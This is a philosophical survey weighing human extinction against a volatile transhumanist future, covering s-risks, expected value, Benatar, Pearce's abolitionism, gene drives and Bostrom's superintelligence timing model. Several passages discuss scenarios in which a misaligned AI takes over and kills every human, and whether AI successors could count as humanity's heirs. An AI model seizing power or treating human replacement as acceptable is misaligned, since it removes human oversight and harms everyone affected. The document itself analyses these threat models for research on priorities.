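# Human extinction versus a volatile transhumanist future: how to weigh them in long-term priorities

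## What exactly is being compared?

Human extinction and survival into a transhumanist future are two broad possibilities for humanity, and philosophers disagree about which is better and by how much. Extinction would end the human line. Survival, if technology keeps advancing, may lead to people with redesigned bodies, minds that run on computers, and settlements around other stars. Such a future is volatile, meaning that its possible outcomes range from much better than extinction to much worse. It could contain almost no suffering or far more than has occurred in Earth's entire history.

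The comparison matters to anyone who wants to improve the long term, because preventing extinction ensures that there is some future but doesn't determine which one. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), liken it to buying lottery tickets over all the futures that might follow. Opinions differ on how valuable those futures are likely to be. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that our descendants might make the future very good, but Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that "might" falls far short of "will". Some of the disagreement is verbal, since "humanity", "extinction" and "survival" can each mean several things.

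### Transhumanism and posthumans

Transhumanism is a movement that advocates using technology to overcome human biological limits. *What is Transhumanism?*, an FAQ from the transhumanist organisation Humanity+, gives the movement's central aims as eliminating ageing and greatly enhancing people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. The means include genetic engineering, drugs, brain implants and, more speculatively, uploading, which would scan a person's brain and run the mind on a computer. An upload is one kind of digital mind, and an artificial intelligence that never had a brain could be another. Transhumanists also see space colonies and rich virtual worlds as places where such beings could live, according to Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*.

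A posthuman is a being whose basic capacities exceed ours so radically that it is no longer clearly human by present standards. According to Humanity+, one could be a biological person with many small augmentations, an enhanced upload, or a wholly synthetic AI. The term does not imply that ordinary humans have died out. It also leaves open most of what posthumans would be like, and Humanity+ concedes that detailed speculation about this will probably fail. That uncertainty is part of what makes a transhumanist future volatile. Digital minds would be easy to copy and might have experiences that no biological brain can have, so they could add enormously to the good or the bad in the world.

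### Whose extinction?

In March 2025 the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, held a debate on whether it is better to reduce the chance of "our" extinction or to raise the value of the futures in which we survive. The philosopher William MacAskill expected the word "extinction" to confuse people, so he distinguished two kinds. Human extinction happens when the population of *Homo sapiens* and all its descendants, including posthumans and uploads, falls to zero. Total extinction happens when no intelligent life that originated on Earth remains. Total extinction entails human extinction, but humans could die out while AIs survive, or while another animal survives and later evolves high intelligence.

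Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, offers a good test case in which no human organisms are left, but many billions of emulated minds live on in computers. They descend from scans of human beings, and each has a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. *Homo sapiens* is extinct, yet many people would find this outcome very different in value from what they usually picture as human extinction. Under MacAskill's definitions, the two also differ, since uploads belong to the human line. The case depends on the emulations being conscious, and Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* rightly describes the capacity of digital minds to suffer as philosophically controversial.

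Suppose that AIs take over, every human and every upload dies, and the AIs run a civilisation for as long as they can. This is human extinction without total extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) argues that from an impartial point of view this need not be a catastrophe, provided the successors have the two properties that make humans special among Earth's species. These are a high capacity for well-being and the intelligence to raise living standards and settle other worlds. Even an AI with no feelings might be an adequate successor if it created large numbers of other beings with good lives.

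The boundary between these cases is unclear. If a synthetic AI can be a posthuman, as Humanity+ holds, then the same machines might count as humanity's heirs or as its replacement, depending on how they came to power and what they kept of us. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the disappearance of a species from the destruction of humanity's future potential, and adds that anyone who says successors could preserve that potential has to define continuity first.

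Definitions of extinction also differ in whether they mention sentience. Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, insisted that a world with no humans and many non-conscious AI systems is an extinction scenario, although the debate's definition mentioned only "earth-originating intelligent life". Greaves avoids the problem by including sentience in the definition, and adds the word "premature" because the heat death of the universe will eventually end all life.

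Estimates of extinction risk depend on these choices. One forum user in the symposium, who counted AI survivors as survival, put the chance of total extinction this century well under 1%. MacAskill gave 1% to 5% for a somewhat different event, a point of no return at which humans and most other mammals die and technological intelligence never evolves again. Greg Colbourn, a campaigner for a halt to advanced AI development, doubted that AI successors would be alive or matter morally, and put the risk that a misaligned superintelligence wipes out the biosphere this century at about 90% without a global moratorium. The three were clearly forecasting different events, though they may well disagree about AI too.

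What counts as preventing extinction also depends on the wording. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, points out the odd implication that someone who cared only about the survival of human-originating civilisation would have no reason to work on AI alignment. If AI took over and killed every human, the AI civilisation that remained would still have originated with humans.

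### What "human" means, and until when

Mogensen doubts that "human" has a single right definition here, because where to draw the line depends on why one cares about survival. Someone who wants to conserve a valuable thing that already exists will include beings who resemble today's people in mind and body, and exclude stranger posthumans. Someone else may care mainly about which values govern the planet and the cosmos beyond it. Our present values are no doubt mistaken in places, but they may still be the best available starting point, given that the alternatives are indifferent nature or whatever species takes over next. On that view, resemblance hardly matters, and our descendants may change beyond recognition provided they "become alien for the right reasons", meaning that we could ratify the steps that lead from us to them, especially the changes in values.

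Whether a transhumanist future counts as survival depends on what one wants to preserve. Someone who cares about values would say that humanity had survived if it gave way to a civilisation of radically altered minds with admirable values, but someone who wants to conserve humanity itself would consider that closer to extinction, even if the resulting world was a good one.

Mogensen compares worlds that share our past and differ in whether humans die out at or before some time *t*. If *t* is the year 2100, for example, we assume survival until then and estimate how well things can be expected to go afterward, including the chance of later extinction. There are good reasons to choose a fairly early *t*. People have more control over survival in the near term, and nuclear weapons and other technologies may make the present era unusually dangerous. With an early *t*, the end of humanity and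 the end of *Homo sapiens* also nearly coincide, so the question of who counts as human mostly doesn't affect who has survived at *t*, though it still matters when we judge how good the later future would be.

We also have to decide what to imagine happening instead of extinction. To judge how bad it is for a pedestrian to be killed by a bus, the philosopher Jeff McMahan recommends imagining that the crash never happened. If we imagined a slightly less severe crash instead, in which she lived a few more weeks with terrible injuries, she would seem to have lost little by dying, so that is clearly the wrong comparison. Mogensen applies the same idea to extinction by removing its cause as completely as possible while keeping the rest of history fixed. The alternative to a nuclear war that kills everyone is then no nuclear war, rather than a war with a few starving survivors.

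Actual interventions may not swap one outcome for another so cleanly. Althaus and Gloor warn that disaster shelters could make survival more likely but lead to worse futures, if the rebuilt civilisation has worse values and fiercer arms races than ours. The method is also hard to apply to climate change, because much of the warming has already happened or is on its way, so imagining a world without it would mean changing the past.

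Mogensen asks about human survival, but the comparison counts the welfare of every being with moral status, including animals and digital minds.

### Existential catastrophes, s-risks and trajectory changes

Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. Under the standard definition, one happens if intelligent life from Earth dies out too early, or if it survives but permanently loses most of its chance of a good future. It goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) presents it alongside human extinction in *Extinction of the human species*. An existential catastrophe can therefore happen without extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a misaligned superintelligence that creates a nearly worthless future but conserves *Homo sapiens*, much as people have conserved giant pandas. Greaves adds the examples of a permanent totalitarian regime and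 a nuclear war after which the survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns. Human extinction, in turn, would not be an existential catastrophe if worthy successors carried on.

The *S-risk FAQ* defines an s-risk, or suffering risk, as a risk of suffering on a scale that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. Althaus and Gloor use a slightly different standard and ask whether the suffering is significant relative to the suffering we should expect in the future and could influence. A risk could meet the first standard but not the second, because in a large enough future, suffering that vastly exceeds all of Earth's so far might still be a small part of the expected total.

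Their best-known example shows why s-risks need their own name. Suppose a future has 10^35 happy individuals, and an event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. Happy individuals still outnumber unhappy ones by ten billion to one, so humanity's potential is largely intact. The event is not an existential catastrophe, except in the weak sense that the future would have been even better if the 10^25 were happy too. But it is an s-risk, because 10^25 miserable lives contain an immense amount of suffering. An empty universe would be an existential catastrophe without an s-risk, while uncontrolled AI could bring both an existential catastrophe and an s-risk.

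This sorting assumes that a civilisation can fulfil its potential while such suffering continues within it. The *S-risk FAQ* acknowledges that someone who thinks a cosmic future is worth having only if it contains no severe suffering will consider every s-risk an existential risk too.

The future can also become better or worse without an existential catastrophe. *Past and future trajectory changes* defines a trajectory change as one that improves the long-term future other than by preventing existential catastrophe. It sets three conditions: the effect must last an extremely long time, it must be something that would not have happened anyway, and it must matter morally. Harmful changes can meet the same conditions. India's caste system, one of the historical candidates, has lasted for thousands of years and probably did great harm, but it is hard to establish whether it was avoidable.

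Definitions of trajectory change vary. The EA Forum's *Trajectory change* entry covers any persistent change to total value at every point in the long-term future, which read literally might include existential catastrophes. In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, MacAskill treats the value of humanity's future as its average value over time multiplied by its duration. Ensuring survival increases the duration, and a positive trajectory change raises the average. Preventing a permanent dictatorship is therefore a trajectory change in his framework, but it counts as existential risk reduction under the narrower definition, which excludes existential catastrophes. The narrower definition is more useful for separating the two priorities. Under either definition, such changes matter for the far future only if something makes them last. Lock-in, the fixing of values or institutions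 for an extremely long time, can do this.

### Expected value, with extinction at zero

Nobody knows which future survival would bring, so extinction has to be compared with a gamble over possible futures. The usual tool is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In a deliberately crude example with invented figures, extinction counts as zero and survival has three possible outcomes.

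| Outcome if humanity survives | Value | Probability, first guess | Probability, second guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | +100 | 30% | 20% |
| Middling | +5 | 50% | 50% |
| Very bad | −100 | 20% | 30% |
| **Expected value** | | **+12.5** | **−7.5** |

On the first guess, the sum is 30 + 2.5 − 20 = 12.5, so survival is better than extinction. On the second, ten percentage points move from the very good outcome to the very bad one, so the sum is 20 + 2.5 − 30 = −7.5 and extinction is better. A shift of only 6.25 points would bring the total to zero, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate the far future that precisely.

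Whether the future's expected value is positive or negative determines whether reducing extinction risk adds or destroys value. Suppose a project cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. On the first guess, it adds 0.05 × 12.5, or about 0.6 units of value. On the second, the same project, saving the same lives, destroys about 0.4 units. The middling outcome barely affects the result, though it is the most likely of the three on both guesses. The result depends mainly on the balance between the extremes, and placing them at equal distances from zero was itself a moral judgement about how much happiness can make up for suffering. Mogensen also leaves open whether expected value is the right way to value a gamble like this.

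A negative expected value also causes a problem for the definition of existential catastrophe. Greaves proposes, roughly, that an event is one if it destroys a large fraction, perhaps 90%, of the expected value of humanity's future, meaning the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. On the second guess, that value is −7.5, and 90% of it is −6.75. An event that changes nothing, such as dropping a teacup, causes a loss of zero, which is more than −6.75, so it would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves acknowledges that the definition works only if extinction is enormously bad, and that people who doubt this need another benchmark, since most of them would still want to call a permanent global tyranny a catastrophe.

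Scoring extinction as zero assumes that nothing that matters would remain afterwards, but something probably would. An engineered pandemic that killed every human would be unlikely to threaten distantly related animals, because genetic distance makes it hard for pathogens to jump between species, and those animals would go on living and suffering. AIs might inherit the planet, and aliens might one day settle the stars that our descendants would have reached. Greaves handles part of this by counting only the difference that humanity makes, which excludes the pleasures of aliens we never meet but still includes whatever our absence would change. If the world without us were worth +20 on the table's scale, extinction would beat survival even on the hopeful first guess. If it were worth −20, survival would win even on the gloomy second one.

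## What would be lost if humanity went extinct?

Anyone weighing extinction against a volatile future has to decide what makes extinction bad. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates going extinct, the process of dying out, from being extinct, the condition that follows. Almost everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it made people suffer or cut their lives short. People disagree about whether humanity's absence afterwards would also be bad, and Torres sorts their answers into three groups.

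Three views of extinction differ over how to judge a catastrophe that kills everyone over the course of a week. Equivalence theorists think it gets worse with each death and stops getting worse after the last one, because they think extinction is bad only insofar as the process of going extinct is bad. Further-loss theorists think the last death makes the catastrophe suddenly worse, perhaps enormously so, because it also removes everything the future would have held. Pro-extinctionists mostly agree that the killing is terrible, but they think a world without people is better than a world with them.

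### If only the dying matters

The philosopher Jan Narveson held an equivalence view. He saw nothing bad in everyone freely choosing not to have children, even if the species ended as a result, and concluded that we have no duty to keep humanity going. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, which roughly holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allowed extinction if it harmed no one's interests against their will.

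Equivalence theorists can still have strong reasons to prevent extinction, since most likely ways of dying out are horrible. Torres, who accepts the view with some qualifications, adds that a catastrophe ending the species would hurt people in ways that other disasters don't. For example, people could no longer truthfully comfort each other by saying that it's not the end of the world. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that many of our activities matter to us partly because we expect later people to value similar things. A generation that knew it was the last might lose interest in its own work well before it died.

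Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought celibacy harmless but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". An equivalence theorist can simply disagree with him. The philosopher John Broome found a problem that is harder to get around. It affects the idea that adding happy people to the world is neither good nor bad, which is a natural basis for an equivalence view.

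Mogensen illustrates the problem with two people. Suppose Afryea exists alone, with a lifetime welfare of 5. Adding Beom-seok, whose life is worth living but has a welfare of only 1, is neutral, so the new world is no worse than the old one. A world where both have 4 is better than one where they have 5 and 1, because it is more equal and contains more total welfare. So two people at 4 are no worse than Afryea alone at 5, although Afryea has lost a unit and the only other change was supposedly neutral. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out a loss. It can also cancel out gains, so people who accept it have trouble saying that survival would be better than extinction, even if every future life were good. Many philosophers tolerate this result because it is odd but not contradictory.

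### The people and goods that would never exist

Derek Parfit compared peace, a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. He thought the difference between the two catastrophes was much greater than the difference between peace and the lesser one. With 8 billion people alive, the lesser catastrophe would kill about 7.9 billion, and extinction would kill another 80 million. If only deaths counted, the lesser catastrophe would be nearly as bad as extinction. Parfit thought extinction was far worse because it would also prevent all later generations from existing. He assumed that 80 million survivors could recover and that their descendants' lives would be worth living.

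The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasts another 10 million years, with a constant population and lives of 100 years, there will be 500 trillion more people. That is over 60,000 times as many as are alive today. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom extended this reasoning to space, arguing that very advanced technology could sustain a vast population of happy people across the reachable universe, so every year of delay wastes lives that people could have lived. Torres cites estimates from this literature of 10^45 people per century in the Milky Way and at least 10^58 in the universe as a whole, if our descendants run digital people on planet-sized computers.

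Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed, even though figures like these seem to be a reason to hurry. If the settled region stays habitable for a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of the total, while raising the chance of ever settling it by one percentage point gains a hundredth. That increase would be worth a delay of ten million years.

The argument relies on the total view, which ranks outcomes by adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. This view implies that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit himself found this implication, which he called the repugnant conclusion, very hard to accept. The total view can also favor extinction. If those 10^58 lives were on average even slightly worse than nothing, their total welfare would make the future vastly worse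 than extinction. Mogensen points out that counting only the human lives that extinction would prevent ignores the animals those humans might displace.

Transhumanists add that extinction would prevent better lives as well as more lives. They hope for youth, greater intelligence, new senses such as echolocation, and pleasures beyond anything we know. But these are only possibilities, and even the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes a hopeful case for humanity's future, describes his subject as "potential, not prophecy".

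Further-loss theorists also mention science, art and the presence of beings who can act for moral reasons. Handfield, in *A good exit*, doubts that works of art matter much once nobody can enjoy them. He imagines that a meteorite is about to wipe out humanity and compares two outcomes. In one, it also destroys all our art. In the other, the contents of the Uffizi Gallery in Florence last a while longer, but one person first suffers something like a hard kick in the shins. He finds it extremely difficult to believe that the art's survival is worth that person's pain.

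Achievement is a stronger reason to want humanity to survive, because a longer history gives people more chances to surpass what came before. But it is a reason only up to a point. The philosopher Thomas Hurka observes that many people think Muhammad Ali's boxing career would have been better without his last fights, even though those fights were respectable by ordinary standards. If the same is true of a species, then once humanity had passed its peak, its history could be better if it ended than if it continued.

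### Keeping humanity itself

Some philosophers think we should preserve humanity for its own sake. G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable in itself because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and that the right response is to want it to continue. Fanciullo explains the idea by comparing humanity to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. Many people want humanity to continue indefinitely but have no wish to make each generation as large as possible. The idea fits this common attitude, which the total view has trouble with.

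This is why a conservative may count radical posthuman change as a loss, even if our descendants end up wiser and happier than we are. On the total view, such a change is pure gain. Cohen thinks we have reason to resist it, because it replaces something valuable, even if the replacement is more valuable. He admits that other reasons can outweigh this one, so a conservative could accept the change if the gain were big enough. If Cohen is right, even the good outcomes of a volatile future would involve a loss that a utilitarian doesn't count.

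Frick's version could be more permissive. If what we should preserve is a set of capacities, posthumans might keep them or even have more of them. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on the concept, notes that Frick leaves open what would count as humanity surviving.

Mogensen doubts that humanity qualifies for this sort of protection. Cohen meant his bias to apply to things that are valuable on the whole, so a few good features don't qualify an unjust institution. People are capable of great evil, and Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would no longer be "a special tragedy" if humankind ended. A conservative who values other species also has a reason to worry about ours. Over the last 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have gone extinct at rates at least as high as those that produced the five great mass extinctions. Mogensen also argues that if survival led to so much suffering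 that the total view favoured extinction, that would be strong evidence that humanity was not valuable on the whole. So conservatism probably can't justify preserving humanity if its future would be bad on balance. Conservatism also faces the problem of greedy neutrality, since adding new people could cancel out the value of preserving humanity just as it cancels other gains.

### Benatar's case against existence

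David Benatar, the best-known pro-extinctionist, argues that coming into existence always harms the person who does so. He begins with four claims:

1. Pain is bad.
2. Pleasure is good.
3. The absence of pain is good, even if nobody exists to benefit from it.
4. The absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody exists who misses out on it.

The asymmetry is between the last two claims. It appeals to people partly because it explains why they think it wrong to create a miserable child but not wrong to refrain from creating a happy one. Someone who never exists avoids pain, which is good, and lacks pleasure, which is not bad. According to Benatar, existing therefore has a disadvantage compared with never existing, and no advantage. He concludes that, because every life contains some pain, it is always better never to be born, and it would be better if there were no more people or other conscious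 beings. He rejects killing and wants humanity to die out by not having children.

Mogensen sets aside objections to the four claims and disputes that the conclusion follows from them. He asks us to consider three possibilities for a man called Csaba.

| Csaba's life | Welfare in first period | Welfare in second period |
|---|---|---|
| Never exists | None | None |
| Mild pleasure throughout | 1 | 1 |
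| Bliss, then mild suffering | 5 | −1 |

Benatar says that a life with some pleasure and no pain would be neither a harm nor a benefit, so we should be indifferent between a life of mild pleasure and never existing. But the life of bliss followed by mild suffering seems clearly better than the life of mild pleasure. If so, it can't be worse than never existing, as Benatar's argument implies it is. He could avoid this objection only by denying that it is ever worth accepting some pain at one time for greater happiness at another, but people make that trade whenever they go to the dentist. The mistake is to assume that something bad plus something neutral must add up to something bad. People who think new happy lives are neutral already had a reason to reject that assumption, because of Broome's example.

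This reply undermines the claim that every life is a net harm, but it doesn't establish that most lives are good. Torres, who is not a pro-extinctionist but has some sympathy with the arguments, also describes a pessimism based on how people actually live, citing some 735 million malnourished people and 50 million in modern slavery. Whether such suffering outweighs the happiness in other lives depends on how one trades the two off, and Benatar's asymmetry can't settle that.

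### Why the last generations might have to stop

Handfield argues for eventual extinction from premises that many opponents of extinction accept. Physics guarantees that *Homo sapiens* will end one day, so humanity can only delay extinction. He assumes that it is better for people to exist if their lives are good enough, and better for them not to exist if their lives are wretched enough.

He then divides humanity into generations. The welfare of generation *i*, when there are *n* generations in all, is

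w_i(n) = p_i + s_i(n),

where p stands for private goods that the generation produces and enjoys itself, such as pleasure, and s for shared goods that it gets from later generations continuing its projects. Suppose that one more generation would add 3 units to the present generation's shared goods but would itself have a welfare of −10. The present generation gains by having children, while on a simple sum the world loses 7. Handfield calls the reason to have the children partial, because it comes from the present generation's own attachments. The impartial reason is to stop.

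He thinks this conflict is almost certain to come if the species lasts long enough. In about five billion years the Sun will swell into a red giant, and Earth will have become too hot to live on long before that. Other stars will die too, and eventually rising entropy will leave too little usable energy for life anywhere. A few terrible centuries would not create the conflict, because later generations might flourish and make up for them, so nuclear war and climate change are unlikely to give us an impartial reason to stop.

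The weak point in Handfield's argument is the inference that lives in a hostile universe would be wretched. Posthumans might redesign their feelings, or live as digital minds that stayed comfortable until the energy ran out, and he agrees that extinction is called for only when nobody can make later lives more pleasant. If he is right about both the physics and the misery, survival will one day become something to avoid, but his argument gives no reason to welcome extinction now.

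### What people alive today stand to lose

Extinction would be a loss even on a person-affecting view, which gives little or no weight to creating new happy people, because it would kill everyone alive. Gregory Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018) estimates the value of preventing extinction on this view. There were 7.6 billion people at the time, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone had died then, they would have lost an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total.

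Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction this century, spread evenly over the years, and a project costing $1 billion a year that cuts that risk by a hundredth. Each year of the project would save about 330,000 expected years of life. Simple division gives roughly $3,000 per year of life, but after allowing for uncertainty, Lewis got a range of $1,500 to $26,000 and a mean of $9,200. That compares badly with the best global health charities but well with extra healthcare spending in rich countries.

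The answer depends heavily on the risk. One commenter assumed a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years and a $1 billion programme that lowers it to 9.9%, and calculated a cost of $125 per life saved. Another doubted that an average year of human life is worth having. Lewis replied that in the 2014 wave of the World Values Survey, most people in every country except Egypt called themselves happy or very happy, though the data left out many poorer countries. The second commenter answered that evolution may have made us overrate our own lives.

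Lewis counted ordinary lifespans, while Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers how much longer existing people might live if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could cure ageing. In the simplest version, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect to live about 1,400 more years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, life expectancy rises when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so by this measure any risk below about 97% is worth taking. Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

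The highest acceptable risk depends on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If people would live another 60 years with it instead of 40 without it, the highest acceptable risk would be a third. Discounting future years also lowers this figure substantially. With a 3% annual discount rate, Bostrom's formula puts the highest acceptable risk for launching now instead of never at about 44%, even if people would live for 1,400 years.

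Waiting could also make the launch safer, at the cost of the people who die in the meantime. Bostrom's model without discounting gives the best delay as

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk if launched today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the risk falls by 10% a year, a starting risk of 50% justifies waiting about nine years, and one of 20% about eight months. At 5%, the best time is now. Richer versions of the model favour getting to the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, when safety researchers would have the actual system to study. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to pause could backfire, and says that the analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

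In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom is alarmed by Bostrom's paper anyway. He objects that it leaves out future generations, and that most people would not accept anything like these risks in exchange for a very long life. Many also care about what happens after they die. He thinks launching superintelligence should at least require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

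Bostrom deliberately restricted the paper to existing people, which is why it looks so different from *Astronomical Waste*. About 170,000 people die every day, so a ten-year delay means more than 600 million deaths before the cure arrives. A civilisation that could last a billion years would lose one part in a hundred million of that time to the same delay.

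## How could a transhumanist future end suffering, or multiply it?

Bostrom's calculations about delay assume that life after superintelligence would be good. People may learn to redesign their own feelings and make life far better than it is today, but they may also learn to create enormous numbers of minds without caring how those minds feel. Several writers have described how a technological future could turn out well or badly, and some of their scenarios are much more speculative than others.

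### Replacing pain with gradients of well-being

The most detailed plan for ending suffering is the abolitionist project of David Pearce, a British philosopher who founded the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+, with Bostrom. In *The Abolitionist Project* (HedWeb, 2007), based on his talks, he argues that wealth, social reform and even eternal youth wouldn't make people much happier for long, because each of us tends to drift back to a partly inherited set-point of mood. He concedes that this is difficult to prove. If he is right, ending suffering means changing the biology that produces it.

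The crudest method is wireheading, stimulating the brain's pleasure centres through implanted electrodes. The pleasure doesn't fade with use, but people in constant, uniform bliss would stop responding to the world and lose interest in raising children, so natural selection would act against it. Ideal mood drugs might avoid those problems, but everyone would have to take them from birth. Pearce prefers genetic engineering, which could give people a much higher baseline level of happiness from the start.

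Pearce's models are hyperthymic people, who are nearly always very happy yet stay energetic and alert. Their mood still varies, and Pearce thinks a mind needs only that variation. Pain is useful because it signals that something is wrong, and a drop from great pleasure to lesser pleasure could signal the same thing. In *The Imperative To Abolish Suffering*, Pearce (2019) imagines replacing today's range of feeling, which he puts at −10 to +10, with a range of +70 to +100. Burning your hand might then take you from +95 to +70, which would still feel better than anything people experience now.

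It is less clear that such a drop would motivate people as strongly as pain does. Someone at +70 would know that the stove was hot but might be slower to pull away. A few people have mutations that stop them feeling pain, which can be lethal. Others feel unusually little pain and function well. So there is good evidence that people could live with less pain, but much weaker evidence that they could live without any.

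Pearce expects parents to choose their children's genes, and most parents want happy children, so he doesn't rely on universal benevolence to bring this about. But he has become pessimistic about the timing. When he and Joy discuss in an interview how artificial intelligence might speed things up (Pearce and Joy 2025, *The Hedonistic Imperative*), Pearce replies that suffering will probably last at least several more centuries. Genomes that produce misery will persist unless all prospective parents agree to edit their embryos, and he thinks progress stalled after the scandal over the Chinese scientist He Jiankui's gene-edited babies.

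Anyone who can reduce suffering can presumably also increase it. In an online discussion, *Transhumanism with Guest Speaker David Pearce*, Pearce replies that the same worry would count against painkiller research, which a torturer could also misuse. The comparison is partly fair, but a painkiller can't make a whole population more miserable from birth.

Pearce has a more ambitious answer to the fear that utopias go wrong. In an essay on Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, published on HedWeb, he argues that if the biology of unpleasant experience no longer existed, nothing could go wrong in the current sense of the words. That holds only if nobody anywhere can suffer, and a blissful population might be bad at noticing misery elsewhere. Pearce himself imagines an alien civilisation that abolished its own suffering, forgot about the subject too early, and so never came to rescue the animals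 on Earth.

### Rewriting wild animals

Pearce wants to help wild animals as well as people. Most wild animals can't be treated individually, so he proposes gene drives. Normally an animal passes each version of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the damage by copying in the engineered version, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. Over enough generations, the change can spread through a whole species, even if it makes individual animals slightly less fit.

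HedWeb's *Compassionate Biology* applies gene drives to SCN9A, a gene that affects how strongly animals feel pain. A drive could spread one of the variants that reduce pain without disabling the animal. Pearce estimates the cost at about $10,000 per species, or several hundred million dollars for the whole biosphere plus a few million a year for maintenance. The change might take two or three years in a fast-breeding insect species, two or three decades in a small vertebrate, and two or three centuries in elephants.

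Those figures seem to cover little more than making the edit and letting it spread. The same gene affects smell, so animals that felt less pain might also be worse at finding food or avoiding predators. If the change harmed them, natural selection would eventually break the drive, and someone would have to release a new one. Reducing Suffering's *Will gene drives reduce wild animal suffering* adds that lowering pain sensitivity across all animals would dramatically change ecosystems. Philosophers have proposed going further by turning predators into herbivores. A text from the Australian National University's philosophy school calls this movement "untethered to the realities of biology or human society".

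Pearce acknowledges that a terrorist could build a gene drive that made every mosquito of some species produce a deadly toxin, and he thinks humanity's record suggests that people are more likely to use gene drives as weapons than to help animals. The basic technology already exists in laboratories, so using gene drives for animal welfare is one of the least speculative proposals for reducing suffering on a huge scale. That also brings the dangers closer than the benefits, because a weapon needs only one malicious user, while careful stewardship of ecosystems needs international agreement.

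### Why Pearce doesn't want extinction

Pearce is a negative utilitarian: he thinks only reducing suffering ultimately matters, though he allows happiness to break ties. Philosophers have long objected that a negative utilitarian ought to destroy the world, since a world without life contains no suffering. Pearce agrees that nonexistence would have been better than the history of suffering that evolution produced, but he denies that this means we should destroy the world.

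His main reason is that "the world has no OFF switch". Nobody can end all life painlessly, so the practical choice is between leaving living things to suffer and redesigning them. He also wants the law to treat human and animal life as sacred. He doesn't believe it is, but he thinks giving up the rule would lead to more suffering. Open talk of ending the world would also drive away people who might otherwise support genetic reform.

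When an interviewer asked whether he would press a painless off button, he avoided a direct answer. He said he would "defer to the wisdom of the Buddha", and asked whether his critics would press an on button that created a second copy of our world, with all its atrocities. The evasion matters because his case against destruction depends on facts that could have been different. Still, that case gives negative utilitarians a reason to care about human survival now. If humanity alone died out, wild animals would go on suffering, and the only species that could ever redesign them would be gone.

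Pearce acknowledges that "existential risk" means something different to him than to Bostrom, whom he calls an "ardent life lover". He also points out that classical utilitarianism, which counts happiness and suffering equally, has an awkward implication too. If someone worked out which arrangement of matter yields the most pleasure per kilogram, its followers would apparently have to convert everything into it, including a civilisation that was already blissful. A negative utilitarian would have no reason to disturb such a civilisation.

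### What humans can't yet imagine

Bostrom hopes more for new goods than for an end to suffering. "Transhumanist Values" points out that chimpanzees can't understand what it is like to be human, with our philosophy, humour and ambitions, and suggests that human ways of thinking and feeling may likewise be a small part of what is possible. On the theory of value he uses, something can already be good for us if we would want it once we were fully acquainted with it. Some of our deepest values might therefore lie in ways of being that our brains can't reach, so he isn't asking people to swap their present values for alien ones.

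In his "Letter from Utopia", a fictional posthuman living such a life tells a present-day reader that "every second is so good that it would blow our minds", and begs for help in coming into existence. Reaching that state would take long lives, greater intelligence and control over mood. People have selfish reasons to want all three, so no great change in human motives seems necessary.

The essays make a fair case that enormously better lives are possible, but give much less reason to expect them. Pearce can point to living people who are unusually happy, but there are no posthumans to observe, and Bostrom could just as easily have written a letter from a horrible future. Brian Tomasik, a writer who gives overwhelming priority to preventing suffering, quotes Bostrom's letter in *Omelas and Space Colonization* and responds with Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness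 depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. He thinks Omelas is better than almost any future we are likely to get, because a real civilisation spread across space would contain far more suffering for each unit of happiness.

### More places and more minds

*Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) describes several ways in which settling space could cause suffering on a vast scale. The most familiar is spreading wild animals. Settlers might make other planets habitable and stock them with Earth's species, and some people think we have a duty to seed life throughout the galaxy. Most wild animals die soon after birth, often painfully, so creating new ecosystems would add to the suffering.

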